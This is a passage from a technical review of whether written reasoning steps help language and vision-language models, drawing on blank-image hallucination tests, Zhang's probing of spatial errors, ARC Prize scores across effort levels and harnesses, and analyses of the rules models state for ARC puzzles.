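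Developers made eight of the models by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about images. Seven scored below the original model's direct answers, and the eighth, Vision-G1, scored 0.6 points above them. Training on long reasoning thus brought almost no benefit on these questions, perhaps because much of the earlier testing of such models had used mathematical problems.

To test whether the models were using the pictures, Kancheti and colleagues replaced each one with a plain grey image. Several reasoning models still beat random guessing on the ordinary questions, by up to six points, so they could sometimes infer the answer from the wording. The researchers then added a "cannot determine" option and made it the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.41% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% of the time when it reasoned step by step. The eight reasoning models chose it between 5.55%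 and 47.73% of the time. One of them, ViGoRL, gave coordinates for a cave entrance below some trees, although the image was blank.

The drop from 76.41% to 43.4% is good evidence that reasoning steps can lead a model to invent visual details, because the two prompts differed only in the request to think first. The reasoning models' scores are harder to interpret. ViGoRL's usual prompt told it to pick the most relevant option when the answer was unclear, and the prompt for one of the 13 question sets told every model never to reply "insufficient information". A model that followed these instructions would fail the blank-image test.

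The main comparison also has weaknesses. For five GPT models, the two prompts gave nearly the same scores.

| Model | Direct (%) | With steps (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.05 | 65.55 | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40 | 67.79 | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65 | 69.00 | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78 | 69.86 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86 | 60.63 | −1.23 |

The GPT-5 models may have reasoned before answering under both prompts. If they did, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Other models may also have written out steps under the "direct" prompt, because it only omitted the instruction to think and did not forbid reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found the same problem in many earlier comparisons.

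Of the eight models trained to reason, six did better without their usual reasoning steps, but by at most 1.84 points. GThinker fell from 62.52% to 39.38% because on many questions it produced only blank lines until it reached the length limit. Its drop reflects a failure to follow an unfamiliar prompt, not how well the model sees.

### The right answer before the writing

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, avoided the prompt problem for 15 open models. Zhang added "Answer: (" after each question and recorded which option letter the model rated as more probable, so the model could not write out steps first. In the chain-of-thought condition, the model wrote up to 512 tokens before Zhang took the same measurement. All the questions, such as whether one shape is in front of another, had two options.

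On 2,850 such questions, steps significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Neutral filler of the same length, placed in a completed turn, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, and showing the picture again after the steps recovered no more than 0.8 points. The loss therefore did not come from the length of the text or from the models using the picture less as they wrote. One set of 500 artificial scenes caused much of the loss. Without it, only three of the eight models did significantly worse with steps, and one did better.

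Zhang then looked at 3,014 cases in which a model was right when it answered directly and wrong after writing steps. The cases came from seven models and three sets of overlapping shapes. In 57% of them, the last spatial relation the model wrote was false. In another 24%, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, mostly when the question reversed the relation. For example, a model wrote that F is in front of K and then had to say whether K is behind F. The other cases contained no clear relation.

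Zhang measured the model's preferred answer again after every sentence to follow each mistake as it happened. The model's probability for the correct option stayed at about 0.73 until shortly before one particular sentence, after which it fell below one half and never recovered. Zhang identified the sentence by this fall, so the sentence's content is more informative than the fall itself. In the artificial scenes, 88% of these sentences that the auditors could judge contradicted the picture, compared with 9.4% of similar sentences from cases where the model answered correctly.

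When a model wrote a false depth relation, its internal state often still contained the correct order. A simple classifier reading that state at the false word recovered the correct order with 88% to 93% balanced accuracy in three models. This weighs against the idea that the models had misread the picture. However, pushing the internal state in the direction the classifier had found did not improve the answers, so the models may not have been able to use the information in that form.

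Some of the 3,014 correct direct answers were also luck. Four of the seven models nearly always chose the lower shape as the closer one, and they scored between 52% and 64% on scenes where that shortcut was right only half the time. Those models had misread the picture from the start. Writing steps made all 13 open models that Zhang tested on those scenes rely less on the shortcut, and InternVL3.5-38B gained 11.6 points as a result. Over the same three sets of shapes, writing steps led the seven models to correct 2,502 wrong direct answers, nearly as many as the right answers they turned wrong.

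Whether steps help thus depends mainly on whether the model writes more accurately than it answers. Let *D* be its direct accuracy and *W* the accuracy of the relations it writes. Let *a* be the share of true relations that its final answer follows, and *b* the share of false relations that it follows. With only two options, a model that departs from a false relation is right, so its accuracy with steps is

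*aW* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *W*).

Subtracting *D* gives the effect of the steps. The results for Molmo-7B-D show why both the accuracy of the written relations and how often the model follows them matter. On the balanced scenes, 93.0% of its written relations were true, against 88.1% of its direct answers to the same questions. But it followed only 79% of the true relations, and 71% of the false ones, so the formula gives an accuracy of about 75.5%, about 12.6 points lower than answering directly.

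The formula holds for any model by definition, but it yields predictions when answers follow the text closely. The effect is then *W* − *D*. On photographs with questions about depth, this difference predicted the change in accuracy to within 1.3 points on average.

In the open models, answers followed the text closely. Zhang kept a model's own steps fixed, removed their conclusion, and swapped the picture for a mirror image, which reversed the correct answer to a left-or-right question. Without steps, the swap changed the answers by an average of 69.6 points on a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture. With the original steps in place, the figure fell to 3.4. Relying on the steps is reasonable when they are true, but the models never used the picture to correct an answer based on any of the 125 false relations in this test.

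None of the six commercial models in the study, which include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, lost significant accuracy from visible steps. Those three also followed a swapped picture even when it contradicted their earlier text. The other three, which Zhang ran with reasoning switched off, followed the text, as the open models had. At least two of the three that followed the picture reasoned privately before answering, so the difference may come from the extra reasoning rather than from better vision. Even Claude Opus 5.5 did not generally correct the relations it had initially got wrong.

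Training can teach an open model to look at the picture again. Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-drawn scenes, pairing the model's own steps with answers that the picture determined. With the old steps kept fixed, the effect of mirroring a photograph rose from 1.3 to more than 90 points. Before the training, chain-of-thought had lowered the model's score on the main questions by 3.0 points, and afterward that loss almost disappeared. This was a pilot on one model, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that poor vision was the main limit.

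### From photographs to grids

Zhang's explanation should apply best to ARC puzzles given to a model as pictures. A model can misplace a bar by one column in its description and then apply the right rule to the wrong grid. This fits the result from Wang and colleagues that GPT-4o did better when it described each picture carefully before reasoning about any of them.

A model has less to get wrong when it describes a grid given as text. In an image, it has to judge "closer" and "in front" from shading, size and overlap, whereas a text grid gives the colour of each cell, and the model can find the cell's position by counting. Moghe and Chin's grids, on which written steps helped so much, also number the rows and columns, so the model can look up the position instead. Running both prompts on the same tasks with and without these numbers, and with the grids turned by 90 degrees, would test the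 misreading view directly on a current model.

Answers also seem to depend less strictly on what the model has already written in rule-finding problems than in Zhang's questions. In Zheng and colleagues' study, models often gave the right answer after stating a wrong rule, probably because the demonstrations were still in the prompt.

Unlike a question about a photograph, an ARC task also gives the model a way to catch some of its misreadings. If it misreads the bar in a demonstration, the rule it infers will often fail to reproduce the known output, and a model that tests its rules can detect the mismatch and reread the grid. The test input has no known output, so a misreading there goes undetected unless the model checks its own description.

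## The view that written steps help once models are trained to reason

An ordinary model that is told to think step by step tends to state one rule and apply it, even if the rule is wrong. A reasoning model can propose a rule, test it on the demonstrations and drop it if it fails, because its training rewarded steps that ended in correct answers. On this view, whether written steps help on ARC depends on that training, and chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores in early 2025 because most of the models had never learned to use the extra text well.

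The scores since 2024 fit this view. Reasoning models have gone from solving 18% of ARC-AGI-1 to solving nearly all of it, and have since done the same on two harder versions. But developers also changed much else between models, and for almost none of these scores was the same model also tested answering directly.

### What the training changes

In the formula Zheng and colleagues used, the model draws its steps from *p*(steps | problem). An instruction to think step by step only adds to the text the model conditions on, while reinforcement learning changes the model's learned probabilities. With the instruction alone, the model still writes the kind of steps that its earlier training made likely. That training included published worked solutions, which mostly leave out false starts.

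In a basic version, the model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer the developer knows. Attempt *i* earns a reward *Rᵢ* of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the average reward. Training then moves the model's weights in the direction

Σ (*Rᵢ* − *b*) ∇ log *p*(stepsᵢ, answerᵢ | problem),

where the last factor is the change that would make attempt *i* more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, *b* is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Attempts that check a rule against the demonstrations will succeed more often than those that don't, so checking becomes more common even though nobody asked for it.

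Companies don't publish most details of how their reasoning systems work. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, describes three techniques that these systems use. A model can write one long chain of reasoning, in which it may detect that it is repeating itself. Developers can also combine partial chains into a better one, for example by using a second model to grade them, or run many chains and take a vote. A reasoning system's high score may therefore come from the grading and voting as well as from what the model learned to write.

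### A search on the moving bar

Suppose the moving-bar task has these two demonstrations, each with its input on the left:

```
demonstration 1       demonstration 2
0 0 0    0 0 0        1 1 1    0 0 0
1 1 1    0 0 0        0 0 0    1 1 1
0 0 0    1 1 1        0 0 0    0 0 0
```

A search in writing could go like this:

1. In demonstration 1 the bar ends up at the bottom, so perhaps shapes fall to the floor.
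2. In demonstration 2 a falling bar would reach the bottom row, but it stops in the middle. Drop the rule.
3. Perhaps the grid turns upside down. Demonstration 1 would then stay as it is, and it doesn't. Drop this rule too.
4. Perhaps every shape moves down one row. Both demonstrations fit.
5. The test bar fills rows one and two of the first column, so it moves to rows two and three.

GPT-4's two-line explanations in 2023 corresponded to stopping after the first step. On this puzzle, stopping there would not have changed the answer, because all three rules give the same output for the test input. It would also have earned the same reward, since the formula above does not score the quality of the steps. A model learns to check its rules only from problems on which an unchecked rule gives the wrong answer.

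Moghe and Chin provide some evidence about which part of this search matters most. Their multi-stage systems ran a similar loop in software, again with DeepSeek V3.2. In the simpler system, five copies of the model each described the patterns they saw, and further copies turned the descriptions into Python programs, which a computer ran on the demonstrations. This system solved 57.5% of the 400 evaluation tasks with two answers allowed per task. When a program reproduced at least half of the demonstrations but not all of them, the model could try once to repair it. Removing this repair step lowered the score by only 0.75 points.

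The more elaborate system let the model request new descriptions when its rule kept failing, and told the new copies which ideas it had already ruled out. It solved 67.25% of tasks, 9.75 points more than the simpler system, and about three-quarters of the tasks that only it solved involved starting over in this way. Abandoning a wrong rule therefore seems to have helped more than repairing it. However, the comparison somewhat favours starting over, because the more elaborate system could also make many more attempts and cost $0.62 per task, against $0.25 for the simpler one.

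### From o1-preview to 98.5%

Most of ARC Prize's published scores for commercial models come from its semi-private tasks, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers. ARC-AGI-1 had 100 semi-private tasks when OpenAI announced o3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private (%) | Cost per task |
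|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o, an ordinary model | 5 | |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18 | |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, low compute | 75.7 | about $200 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | 87.5 | about $20,000 |
| June 2025 | o3 as released, high effort | 60.8 | $0.50 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, max effort | 89.0 | $0.02 |
| November 2026 | best models | 98.5 | |

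o1-preview clearly outperformed GPT-4o when tested on enough tasks. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, ARC Prize measured 21.2% for o1-preview and 9% for GPT-4o, whereas Wu and colleagues had found that o1-preview solved nine tasks and GPT-4o eight in a sample of 50. It is less clear that training to reason caused the improvement, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 21% on the same public tasks and took 0.3 minutes per task, compared with 4.2 for o1-preview.

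The jump to o3-preview was much larger, and three things besides its reasoning may have contributed. According to François Chollet's announcement, reproduced by Willison (2024), OpenAI had trained the system on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. OpenAI also told ARC Prize to set a separate parameter for the number of samples, so the system apparently compared many chains of reasoning before answering. Finally, running the system cost far more than any user would spend. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored 53% at medium effort, according to Chollet and colleagues, and 60.8% at high effort. Cheaper models have since caught up with o3-preview. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher than both versions at a ten-thousandth of the low-compute version's cost.

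Models trained to reason did not always score well. In June 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.8% and an updated version scored 21.2%. The closest ARC Prize came to a fair comparison at that time was between two xAI models that each cost about a cent per task. Grok 3 Mini, a small reasoning model run at low effort, scored 16.5%, while the much larger Grok 3, without extended reasoning, scored 5.5%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 took longer to rise. In June 2025 no commercial model passed 9% on it, and by December the best had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025). As of November 2026, ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

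Entrants to ARC Prize's competition must run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they can't call commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the results of 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% of the fully private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses several agents built on an open-weight model to write programs, test them and revise the results. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so we can't tell from the score how much the written reasoning contributed.

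### One model at several levels of effort

Comparing one model at different effort levels controls for most of the differences between developers. The table shows semi-private scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model | Benchmark | Low | Medium | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | ARC-AGI-1 | 84.0 | — | 87.0 | 89.0 |
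| DeepSeek V4 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 46.0 | — | 56.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC-AGI-1 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-1 | — | — | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | — | — | 88.3 | 90.4 |

More reasoning never lowered a score and usually raised it, though the gains shrank at higher settings. The gains on ARC-AGI-1 are small in absolute terms. DeepSeek's five points are about five tasks out of 100, which could be chance. Its gain on ARC-AGI-2 is about 18 tasks out of 120. Even if the model had gained 28 tasks and lost ten, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be 0.005.

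The calculation view predicts larger gains on ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks combine more rules. The gains there were larger in percentage points, but a model that already solves 84% of tasks has little room to improve, so the share of failures removed by extra effort is a fairer measure. Going from low to max effort removed 31% of DeepSeek's failures on ARC-AGI-1 and 29% on ARC-AGI-2. Going from low to high effort removed 33% and 26% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures. By this measure, extra reasoning helped about as much on ARC-AGI-1, the easier benchmark, as on ARC-AGI-2.

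ARC Prize also publishes which of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks DeepSeek V4 Flash solved at each effort level. Of the first 30 tasks, listed by identification code, it solved 11 at low effort and 18 at max. All seven changes were gains. If the two levels were equally good, the probability of all seven going in the same direction would be 0.016. By contrast, DeepSeek V3.2 apparently lost about a third of the tasks it had solved with direct answers when it was given a reasoning field. Between high and max effort, V4 Flash gained three of the 30 tasks and lost three, so at that point the extra text mostly changed which tasks it solved.

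The table has no scores without reasoning, though ARC Prize has run that condition for at least two models. Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize*, a copy of the leaderboard from March 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with thinking set to "none" alongside their thinking versions but gives no scores for the runs without thinking. Those runs would still be an imperfect control if the models wrote steps in their visible replies.

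### Reasoning kept from one move to the next

In ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, a model makes many moves in a game and has to learn the rules as it goes. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. At first the best models could hardly play, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026.

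Part of the difficulty came from the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. But if it had worked out over ten moves that a lever opens a door, it might have to work that out again on the eleventh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages, including early observations, once the history passed 175,000 characters.

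OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and replaced the history with a summary when it grew too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI added the two settings one at a time and saw an improvement from each, but it published a score only for both together, so we don't know how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

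ARC Prize has since run both setups itself on the semi-private games and reports the scores and total costs in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By then, the standard harness let a model carry forward notes of its choice, and the "provider adapter" kept the model's reasoning and compacted long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
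| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the standard harness, more effort raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model needed fewer moves when it thought more before each one. With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum at every effort level. Later models show similar gaps. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning kept and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2%. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores in ARC Prize's general results table therefore appear to come from the adapter.

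The same thing can happen with the text a model includes in its reply. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it noticed that the GPT and Gemini models replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", while other models wrote out their reasoning, so it changed its prompt. A model that replies with only an action leaves no notes for its next move.

These results are good evidence that the content of a model's earlier reasoning is useful to it later. They are weaker evidence about ARC-AGI-1 and 2, where a model answers a single puzzle and has no earlier moves to forget. The memory also does not have to be private reasoning. Frieder's agents wrote confirmed rules, ruled-out guesses and reusable scripts to files, and scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open-weight model. Chollet has acknowledged that using different settings for different providers raises a question of parity,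 and told The Decoder that he accepts the differences if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

Reasoning models look less capable on ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues published in 2026. A program generated the puzzles, so they could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers checked each puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test inputs instead of the usual one.

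The best of the eight open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input on 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.17%. If the model had either found a puzzle's rule and applied it without error or solved none of the inputs, it would have solved all ten on 63% of the puzzles. If its success on each input were independent of the others, the figure would be about 1%. The actual figure lies between the two, so the model often had an approach that worked on some inputs and failed on others, as "shapes fall to the floor" does in the moving-bar puzzle. Unsolvable inputs probably don't explain the failures, because the eight models between them solved all ten inputs on 68.88% of the puzzles.

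Mondorf and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch. Both output a grid without writing any steps. VARC, a vision transformer with about 18 million parameters, learns a numerical code for each puzzle from its demonstrations. TRM, the Tiny Recursive Model, has about 7 million parameters and passes the grid through the same two layers repeatedly.

| Model | Written steps | Demonstrations per puzzle | Test inputs solved (%) | All ten solved (%) |
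|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | yes | 3 | 63.48 | 23.17 |
| VARC | no | 3 | 17.59 | 2 |
| TRM | no | 3 | 7.43 | 0.1 |
| VARC | no | 24 | 77.4 | 58.3 |

VARC did better than three of the eight reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B, which scored 10.50% with its thinking mode on. Qwen3-32B has more parameters than Qwen3.5-27B and also writes long reasoning, yet it solved a sixth as many inputs. Either the quality of training to reason varies widely, or other improvements between the two generations matter more.

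With 24 demonstrations per puzzle, VARC beat every reasoning model. The comparison is unequal, since the language models saw only three demonstrations and VARC trained on its 24 over 1,000 passes. Still, the result shows that a model can learn most of these rules without written steps when it has many examples. Written steps may help most when examples are scarce, as they usually are in ARC. Zheng and colleagues saw direct answers do better when examples were plentiful.

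The reasoning models also seem to encode some information about the rule before they write anything. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after it read the third demonstration. Two puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring, had more similar states than two that call for different operations in 73.4% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Restricting the comparison to puzzles that look alike lowered this only to 71.6%. The researchers note that this is a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses the information to solve puzzles.

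### Practice on ARC, tools and the missing control

Models may have improved on ARC partly by practising on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that even the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 and 2 tasks may have leaked, since they have passed through commercial servers. The eight reasoning models in the ConceptARC-100 study averaged 54.39% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31.18% on the new puzzles. The new puzzles may be harder, but Beger and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did worse when arbitrary symbols replaced the usual digits, which also suggests some fitting to the format.

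Training on ARC puzzles can raise scores a lot without any written steps. Moghe and Chin cite TRM's score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 after such training. According to a later analysis they also cite, about 10 of those points came from averaging over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and a single prediction step gave about 94% of the final accuracy. So higher scores from reasoning models do not by themselves show that better reasoning caused the gain. TRM's much lower score of 7.43% on ConceptARC-100 also fits this, though that test left out the altered copies.

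Tool use also makes the comparison harder. Running a program on the demonstrations checks a rule exactly, while a model that checks in writing can miscount. The competition entries and Moghe and Chin's larger systems could run programs, but the models in ARC Prize's single-model tests on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 could not, so differences between their scores partly reflect how rules were checked.

The effects of prompting and training are hardest to separate in DeepSeek V3.2, because its training to reason stays in the weights even with the thinking mode off. Every condition in Moghe and Chin's experiment used those weights, so the gain from the reasoning field is an effect of the prompt on this model. The same prompt may not help a model without that training, and a nearly identical one lowered the score of the older DeepSeek-V3.

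Comparing the two DeepSeek models supports the training view better than any leaderboard score does, because they did about equally well when answering directly. If the newer model, V3.2, had mainly memorised more ARC puzzles, its direct answers should have improved too, unless it could recall the solutions only in words. But the older model's test items were probably easier, so V3.2 may have been somewhat better at direct answers than the scores imply, and some of its improvement would then not come from writing out steps.

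## Whether the difficulty lies in finding the rule or in carrying it out

The four views differ on which part of an ARC task is hard for a language model. On the calculation view, the hard part is carrying out the rule, so a model should often state the right rule and then write the wrong grid. If written steps disturb pattern matching, a model that reasons in words should mostly fail by stating a wrong rule, as Zheng and colleagues found with number lists. On the misreading view, a model should make errors in both parts, and many more of them when the puzzle is a picture. On the training view, reasoning models have learned to search for rules, so extra reasoning should mainly help them find the right rule more often.

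When puzzles are given as text, recent reasoning models mostly fail at finding the rule. When puzzles are given as pictures, the models often state the right rule and still get the grid wrong. It is less clear whether writing out steps helps models find the rule or carry it out, because hardly any studies have measured both with and without written steps.

### The rules that three models stated

Beger and colleagues collected the most direct evidence. They gave the 480 ConceptARC tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, once as text and once as pictures. Each model had to return both an output grid and the rule in words, so the researchers could judge them separately. They also varied o3's reasoning effort and let the models write and run Python in some conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct grids, with one answer per task.

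| Model | Input | Low effort | Medium effort | Low, with Python | Medium, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 68.3 | 77.1 | 67.9 | 75.6 |
| o3 | pictures | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | — | 60.2 | — | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | pictures | — | 5.2 | — | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | — | 66.0 | — | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | pictures | — | 4.2 | — | 5.8 |

People who saw the tasks as pictures and drew their answers in an editing tool got 73.0% right. At medium effort, o3 beat them when given the tasks as text, but no model came close when given pictures. More effort did not improve o3's score on pictures, which went from 6.7% to 5.6%, a difference of five tasks. Access to Python helped much more, probably because o3 could use image-processing libraries to recover the grid.

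When the puzzles were presented as text, giving the models Python slightly lowered every score. If the models had known the right rules and only miscopied cells, exact calculation should have helped. This is only weak evidence that the difficulty lies in finding the rule, since a model can ignore a tool, but the rules the models stated also suggest it.

The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the idea the task's designers had in mind. An unintended rule works on the demonstrations but relies on something else. A wrong rule fails on at least one demonstration. In one task, the solver has to remove the highest and lowest of several shapes in a grid. Claude stated that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encodes their colour, and deleting the first two, which reproduces the demonstrations but gave the wrong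 test grid. o3 proposed deleting every shape of the smallest size, which doesn't fit the demonstrations. Sorting the rules takes judgement, and when four people independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

The next table covers the medium-effort runs with Python and gives numbers of tasks, converted from the published percentages. "264 of 275" means that o3 stated the intended rule on 275 tasks and got the grid right on 264 of them.

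| Model and input | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Missing or unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 264 of 275 | 76 of 137 | 23 of 65 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude, text | 212 of 276 | 25 of 70 | 24 of 102 | 3 of 32 |
| Gemini, text | 210 of 221 | 57 of 105 | 23 of 147 | 0 of 7 |
| o3, pictures | 98 of 192 | 27 of 89 | 15 of 171 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude, pictures | 19 of 69 | 2 of 14 | 11 of 330 | 1 of 67 |
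| Gemini, pictures | 22 of 113 | 1 of 27 | 5 of 327 | 0 of 13 |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 and Gemini rarely failed to carry out an intended rule. Of o3's 117 wrong grids, 11 came with an intended rule, 61 with an unintended rule and 42 with a wrong rule. Claude failed to carry out an intended rule 64 times, but some of these failures were formatting errors. Accepting grids in formats other than the requested one raises its score by about 20 tasks.

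When o3 used an unintended rule, it still produced the correct test grid 55% of the time, so its score overstates how often it found the rule the designers meant. About 27% of o3's right grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of the rules people gave with right grids were missing or unclear, and nobody collected rules for their wrong grids.

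People also seem to make a different kind of mistake. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) turned people's wrong ARC answers into programs, which suggest that people often settle on a rule simpler than the intended one. The three models' unintended rules were often more complicated. For a task that asks for one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 described a five-stage procedure that calculates the shortest repeating stretch of each row and then of the list of rows.

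Other rules used the digits that stand for colours, for instance by treating the larger number as special. A model that relies on these incidental numerical values should do worse when arbitrary symbols replace the digits. When Beger and colleagues made this change, GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by about 14 points in each of two runs.

### What extra effort changed

The same data allow a test of whether more reasoning produces more correct rules. The table compares o3's two effort levels on text input without Python, again by number of tasks.

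| | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 257 | 262 |
| Unintended rule | 99 | 136 |
| Wrong rule | 118 | 81 |
| Missing or unclear rule | 6 | 1 |
| Right grid | 328 | 370 |

With extra reasoning, o3 produced 37 fewer wrong rules and 37 more unintended ones, which fit the demonstrations but aren't what the designers meant. The number of intended rules barely increased. This would be expected if o3 spent the extra effort on checking, because a check can eliminate a rule that fails on a demonstration but can't choose between two rules that both fit.

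So the training view is partly right. o3 seems to search and check, and this raised its score, but about half of the extra correct grids (20 of 42) came with unintended rules. The labels for individual tasks are noisy. The researchers ran 48 test cases three times, and o3's rule got the same label in all three runs on only 54% of them. The overall shares were more stable, and the shift of 37 tasks is larger than run-to-run noise would usually produce.

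### Right rules and wrong grids on pictures

o3 was worse at both finding the rule and carrying it out when it was given pictures instead of text. It stated the intended rule on 192 tasks, down from 275 with text, and got only 98 of those 192 grids right. Errors in carrying out the rule accounted for more of the loss. If o3 had carried out its 192 picture rules as reliably as its text rules, it would have got about 86 more grids right. If it had instead found as many intended rules as it did with text, but carried them out only as reliably as it did with pictures, it would have gained at most 42.

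In most of these failures, the model seems to have misread the grid, often while applying the right rule. Among the picture answers the researchers could judge, at least 93% of each model's grids followed its stated rule. But the researchers also saw visual errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The models got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or gave a colour the wrong number.

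An earlier count by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. They traced each of GPT-4o's failures on MiniARC pictures to its earliest mistake, and only one of 44 began with the model misapplying a rule to a grid it had read correctly. When GPT-4o described each picture first, four of 37 failures began this way.

If pictures mainly make the output grid harder to write, a model might do best by using a picture to find the rule and text to apply it. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* tests this by splitting each task into two calls. In the first, the model sees the demonstrations and writes a rule in words. In the second, it receives that rule, the demonstrations and the test input, and writes the output grid. The table shows the percentage of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks that each model solved with one answer.

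| Model | One call, all text | Rule from text, grid from text | Rule from pictures, grid from text | Rule from pictures, grid from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.25 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Pictures raised scores by 3.0 to 3.5 points when models used them to find the rule. When models used them to carry out the rule, scores fell by 7.25 points for GPT-4o, 15 for Gemini and 20.5 for o4-mini. These losses are far too large to be noise, but the gains amount to only 12 to 14 tasks out of 400. With plain text, o4-mini scored 42.25% in this comparison and 40.5% in another in the same paper, so differences between runs could account for a good part of a three-point gain. However, all three models gained, so a small real effect is likely.

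This gain seems to conflict with the results of Beger and colleagues, whose models stated the intended rule much less often from pictures than from text. The difference probably arises because the second call still included the demonstrations as text. A model that had misread a picture could use the text to correct its rule, so the 3-point gain measures the benefit of having the puzzle in both forms.

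The table also shows that when everything stays in text, writing down the rule before the grid adds 2.25 points for GPT-4o and 0.25 for each of the two reasoning models. The reasoning models had probably already worked out a rule in their private reasoning steps.

Finally, the researchers checked answers by drawing the model's predicted grid, showing it to the same model next to the demonstrations and asking whether the grid followed the same pattern. If the model answered no, it tried again, for up to three rounds. This raised o4-mini's score from 42.25% to 44.75%, while checking in text raised it only to 43.25%. Combining the picture check with rules found from pictures gave 46.75%. The model evidently misses many errors when it checks its own grid, whether as a picture or as text.

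### Steps written as programs

A more reliable check is possible if the model writes its rule as a program. For the moving bar, the program could be:

```
def transform(grid):
    empty_row = [0] * len(grid[0])
    return [empty_row] + grid[:-1]
```

The program adds an empty row at the top and removes the last row, so every shape moves down by one. A computer can run the program on each demonstration input and discard it if the result differs from the known output, without querying the model. If the program passes, the computer runs it on the test input and makes no copying errors.

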